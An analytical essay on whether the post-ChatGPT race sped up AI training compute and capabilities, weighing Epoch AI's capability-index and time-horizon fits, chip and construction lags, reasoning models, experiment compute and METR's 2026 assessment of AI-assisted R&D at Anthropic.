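If the race caused a lasting speed-up through new buildings, several models from at least two companies should lie above the fivefold line by June 2027, when the last window closes. Using the longest total lag from the Carnegie figures, 41 months, moves the deadline to November 2027. If developers publish enough to estimate their models' compute and none of the models is above the line by then, lead times can't explain the absence of a speed-up.

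Construction records already make a large increase in the growth rate unlikely. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a frontier run will use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by June 2027. If growth rose to sevenfold a year at the start of 2025, the figure will be 4.7 × 10²⁸. At 40% utilization over nine months, a developer would need the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s for the first run and 5 million for the second. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million, by Epoch AI's estimate of November 2026. A developer could combine sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, but the larger run would still need about three times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

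If chip growth stays at its current rate, growth in training compute should slow. New chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. Together these give growth of about 3.5-fold a year if the largest runs don't use a rising share of the chips. Leading developers can beat that for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If training compute kept growing sevenfold a year for several more years while chip capacity grew 2.5-fold, that would be evidence that the model leaves out something important.

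A new acceleration in chip sales would change the forecast, and it would appear first in the sales figures. Epoch AI reported on 4 November 2026 that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, had doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments in one quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and paying for more chips may get harder. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, the cash capex of the five largest cloud companies was due to overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would depend on savings, borrowing or new shares.

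Under the delayed-response model, a company's spending should rise first, then its computing capacity, and then its large training runs. If a company's training compute jumped before its capital spending or its share of rented chips did, the model would be wrong for that company. Outsiders can currently test this only for xAI and, in part, OpenAI, because the test requires knowing when all three increases happened.

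None of these predictions covers the possibility that growth in training compute would have slowed without ChatGPT. This is plausible because training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and someone has to provide the money. A chart of training compute cannot test it, because growth would look steady if ChatGPT had prevented a slowdown, so the sceptic's complaint is right on this point. The evidence would have to come from budgets and plans that predate ChatGPT, such as Microsoft's from April 2022.

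## When faster growth in capabilities should appear, and whether it has

As far as outsiders can estimate, the largest training runs stayed on or below their old trend through 2026. But scores on capability tests began rising faster in 2024, before any large new data center had produced a model. Developers can improve their models without a larger run, and some methods take only months.

### Faster routes than a larger run

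DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its model V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days later. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that R1 took another 6 × 10²³, or 18% more. The cluster that pretrained V3 in 55 days could have done the extra training in about ten days. DeepSeek probably started work on R1 before it released V3, but the extra training needed no new hardware.

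R1 was much stronger than V3. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. The best non-reasoning models took about a year to improve by that much.

A much larger training run does not guarantee a better model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In the data that Epoch AI used, the horizon was 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, although Grok 4 probably took seven or eight times as much training compute. Both horizons have wide error ranges, so the two models were roughly level.

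Each way of responding to ChatGPT has its own earliest date. The dates in the table are rough and refer to released models.

| Response | What it requires | Earliest visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| More tuning of a finished base model | Trainers and a few chips | First half of 2023 |
| Moving staff or merging teams | Chips the company already has | Late 2023 |
| More experiments | New or rented chips | First half of 2024 |
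| A larger run on new chips | Space and power in existing buildings | May 2024 |
| A larger run in a new building | Construction and a power supply | January 2025 |

OpenAI's late tuning of GPT-4 on ChatGPT conversations is an example of the first response, and Google's Gemini is an example of the second. The date for experiments is the second quarter of 2023, when chip sales jumped, plus about three months for installation and at least six for research, training and tests. The last two dates are when the windows for training compute begin.

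### The bend in the ECI

Epoch AI fixes the ECI at 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at 150 for GPT-5. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the scale is otherwise arbitrary, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

To test for a speed-up, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to these records, tried 5,000 dates for where the lines meet, and chose the date that gave the smallest squared errors.

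| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two lines fit the records better than one on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. In 2,000 random resamples of the records, two lines scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. This is good evidence of a speed-up, but there are only 17 records, and Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve.

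The date is much less certain than the speed-up. The interval for the date starts three days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and ends more than three weeks before it released its first reasoning models.

One reason for the bend is that the best score hardly rose for a year. In the same data, it rose 7.2 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, only 1.5 points in the next 13 months, and then 19.5 points in the year to April 2025. GPT-4 was so far ahead that no rival beat its score until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. Companies that had started to compete after ChatGPT spent that time catching up, which does not raise the best score. The slow year lowers the growth rate before the bend and makes the later rate look faster.

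### The time horizon and the April 2026 study

Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024. Because the horizon grows exponentially, a speedup of that size would shorten a doubling time of seven months, for example, to five.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A flexible curve can match past data and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

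The first three measures had accelerated. Across all three, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some steadily accelerating curves predicted single measures nearly as well, so the study does not establish how fast growth is now.

Epoch AI also checked whether the speed-up came from companies releasing models more often. A company facing competition may release three small improvements instead of one large one, which could make progress look faster on a chart of releases even if its pace hadn't changed. The speed-up remained when Epoch AI drew straight lines between record scores and compared the scores day by day.

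WeirdML showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed one.

### The pace through late 2026

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six for non-reasoning models. The reasoning trend was a straight line with no sign of a second bend. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, half a point above the line.

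By November the record was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia. Epoch AI's September trend line gives 168 to 169 for that month, and 174 is near the top of its 90% prediction interval. The November record and the September trend are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and tests. GPT-4, for example, had 126 points in the September edition and 122 in November's.

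The two fixed scores allow a comparison that partly avoids this problem. In every edition of the index, the frontier rose from 130 to 150 between June 2024 and August 2025, or about 18 points a year. It then rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, or about 19 a year. The pace from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 was only about 15 points a year, so Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, either ended a slower stretch or was a single large step. Scores above 150 can still change when Epoch AI refits the index.

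Time horizon measurements can't show whether growth sped up again. Globaia reports that the frontier had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Why the ECI may bend before reasoning models arrive

The ECI's best-fitting date for the speed-up is April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the April date is too early, and the fitting method could explain the difference.

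On that day, the line for reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis stands at 137.3 and the line for the others at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. The two lines rise by 14.2 and 6.4 points a year. Extended backwards, the faster line meets the slower one

4.7 ÷ (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

earlier, in about February 2024. Connected lines cannot represent a jump, so a fit of that kind tends to put the bend near the point where the lines would cross. A jump in September could therefore produce a bend dated to the spring.

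This is only part of the explanation, because non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster. Their best score rose from 127.6 in April 2024 to 134.3 in October and 137.6 the following February, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. That is about 11 points a year, well above the six-point average, although starting the count at the end of a slow year inflates the figure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is the best example of a large gain in capability with little extra training compute. Its time horizon was 19 minutes in the data Epoch AI used, against five for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about 30% more than GPT-4. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, a model released at that time would have used about six times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI based its estimate on Anthropic's account of the training cost. For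 some other models, such as GPT-4o, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to test whether compute explains the scores.

### Which responses were fast enough

The best-fitting date for the start of faster growth in the ECI is a little over 16 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the time horizon began growing faster 22 to 23 months after the launch. Both dates are too early for models trained at new sites such as Colossus and Abilene.

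New chips in existing buildings could have contributed to faster growth by October 2024, but hardly by April. Llama 3 405B, the main product of Meta's first large H100 clusters, scored 129.0 on the ECI when it came out in July 2024, a point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The models from the new clusters also rarely held the record. Grok 3 scored 139.1, below the 142.7 that o1 had reached in December 2024, and Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, which was three months older. A stronger setting of GPT-5.5, trained at least partly in Abilene, took the record with 161.7, but this was only 1.6 points above the existing line. The new capacity did not start the frontier's faster trend, though it may have helped sustain it.

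That leaves tuning, staff and experiments, which match the dates but are harder to observe than buildings, because outsiders can look up when a company cleared land in Texas but rarely learn when it doubled a research team.

### Reasoning models and the tests that suit them

Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation for the speed-up after September 2024. Despite its size, GPT-4.5 scored only one point more than o1-mini, which came out five months earlier, and five points less than o1. R1's gain over V3 came from further training of the same base model, so model size and pretraining data can't explain it.

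The method also spread quickly. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, and Google and Anthropic released reasoning models within the next five weeks. Copying the method needed little new hardware at first. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, but thinks the figure may have reached 100% for Grok 4. A developer that wants to keep improving its models this way soon needs more chips and has to wait for them.

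Even if this account of the method is right, general ability may not have sped up. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can verify the answer, and the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. But WeirdML, the only one of the four measures that didn't show acceleration, also involves writing code, so a narrow set of subjects can't be the whole explanation. Either WeirdML's unusual conditions matter or its data begin too late to show acceleration.

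Gains on verifiable tasks still count when looking for a race effect. Competition may have encouraged them, because companies sell their models for programming and compare them with rivals' on public benchmarks. The critic's point affects what can be inferred from the ECI about writing, judgement or planning, for which no comparable long series exists.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a bigger research budget could raise capabilities while the largest run stays the same size. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

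*software progress* ∝ *labour*^0.55 × *R&D compute*^0.45

Labour includes the work of people and of AI systems, and R&D compute is what the company uses to test ideas. Neither is much use alone, because researchers come up with the ideas and need chips to test them.

OpenAI's growth in 2024 provides a rough test. Its total capacity grew about fourfold that year, and most of its compute went to experiments. If compute for experiments also grew fourfold while staff stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of 4^0.45 ≈ 1.9, close to the 1.85 that Epoch AI found for the ECI.

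The match is probably a coincidence. OpenAI's capacity grew fourfold again in 2025, so by the formula the pace should have nearly doubled again, but the ECI trend stayed straight into the summer of 2026. New ideas may have become harder to find as quickly as the budget grew, which the formula leaves out. Still, the calculation suggests that experiments could have had a large enough effect to explain the speedup in 2024, and the chips arrived early enough. But no developer has published how its compute for experiments changed from quarter to quarter, so outsiders can't test whether progress followed it.

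DeepSeek's case limits how much experiments can explain. R1 came within three points of o1 a month after o1's release, though DeepSeek had far less compute than OpenAI. Copying a method evidently takes much less research than finding it, so experiment budgets should matter most at the company that finds it first.

### What would show that competition was behind it

Competition could have sped up growth in capabilities through reinforcement learning or through experiments, so it is not an alternative explanation to either. A company that fears its rivals may hire faster, move chips to research, choose profitable tasks to train on, or release a model sooner. A chart of capabilities would show the same bend whether fear of rivals prompted these decisions or the company would have made them anyway.

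Dated internal records would be the most useful evidence. For reasoning models, they could show when OpenAI started the work that led to o1, and whether the project's staff or budget changed after a rival's launch. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI produced such emails about Microsoft's investments. If OpenAI had planned and funded the o1 project before December 2022, ChatGPT's success can at most have brought the release forward.

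Testing the other explanations requires different evidence. Developers could publish scores for one base model before and after reinforcement learning, both on tasks that a program can check and on tasks that it can't. Quarterly figures for experiments would show whether research budgets rose before the scores did. A long-running test of writing or judgement, with results back to 2022, would show whether the speed-up extends beyond mathematics and code. Without such a test, the data are consistent with both the critic's view and Epoch AI's study.

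OpenAI set ten of the 13 records among reasoning models up to June 2026, Google two and Anthropic one. This is weak evidence that if competition sped up the frontier, it did so mostly by pushing OpenAI, which was already ahead, to move faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a later speed-up at one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

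METR's report is widely quoted for its conclusions that Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as before, and that the main reason is AI assistance rather than faster growth in compute. METR is much more confident that compute growth is not the main reason than that AI assistance is.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. By Globaia's reading of METR's chart, growth on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. That is a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

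When METR included models from other developers, the factor fell to 1.4. That figure is more accurate if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and was partly catching up. It is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. The slow start may also matter here, because METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

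Epoch AI's scores for released models offer a rough outside check. Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 22.4 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, the same ratio that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5. But this result depends heavily on Fable 5. If the series ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the ratio is 1.3.

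Judging by the public models alone, Anthropic could therefore have made one large step and otherwise kept its old pace. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out. METR had scores for them, which raised its estimate to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. But Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who think a single jump fits the data as well as a lasting speed-up does.

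METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but calls this figure a guess with substantial uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. AI assistance therefore explains the pace of October 2026 better than the start of the speed-up.

If the pace of progress doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone multiplied the pace by 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 and everything else multiplied it by 1.15. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic evidence, an informal staff poll in which people using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Being faster at one's own tasks does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, and respondents put little effort into their answers.

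METR wrote that it was confident the acceleration was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Anthropic's training runs may still have grown, but their growth did not speed up at the time of the bend. METR's statement covers only training compute, so it does not rule out a larger budget for experiments.

Tadepalli's objection concerns those experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company gains more from each chip it gives them, so it has a strong reason to expand R&D compute in proportion. He estimates that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half if that expansion is counted separately. For example, if AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its compute for experiments, the formula gives a factor of 1.46 from labour and 1.37 from compute, which together double the pace.

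His argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, and outsiders cannot verify what it did. The dispute is also partly about how to assign credit, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute without the AI assistance. Separating the effects of compute and AI assistance still matters for measuring lags, because software assistance can spread through a company in weeks, while chips for experiments have to be ordered, delivered and installed.

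### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up research, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

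METR's access and independence make the report better evidence than a company's own claim. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But readers must trust METR's judgement about the data it could not publish, and the report covers only one company.

The speed-up began about 34 months after ChatGPT's launch, late enough for new data centers to have contributed. The first buildings at Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana were running four months before the date METR uses for the speed-up. If Anthropic used some of the chips there for experiments, a commitment made by early 2024 affected its models through research about 20 months after workers began clearing the land. Data on how much compute Anthropic gave to experiments in each quarter of 2025 would show whether this happened and test Tadepalli's estimate.
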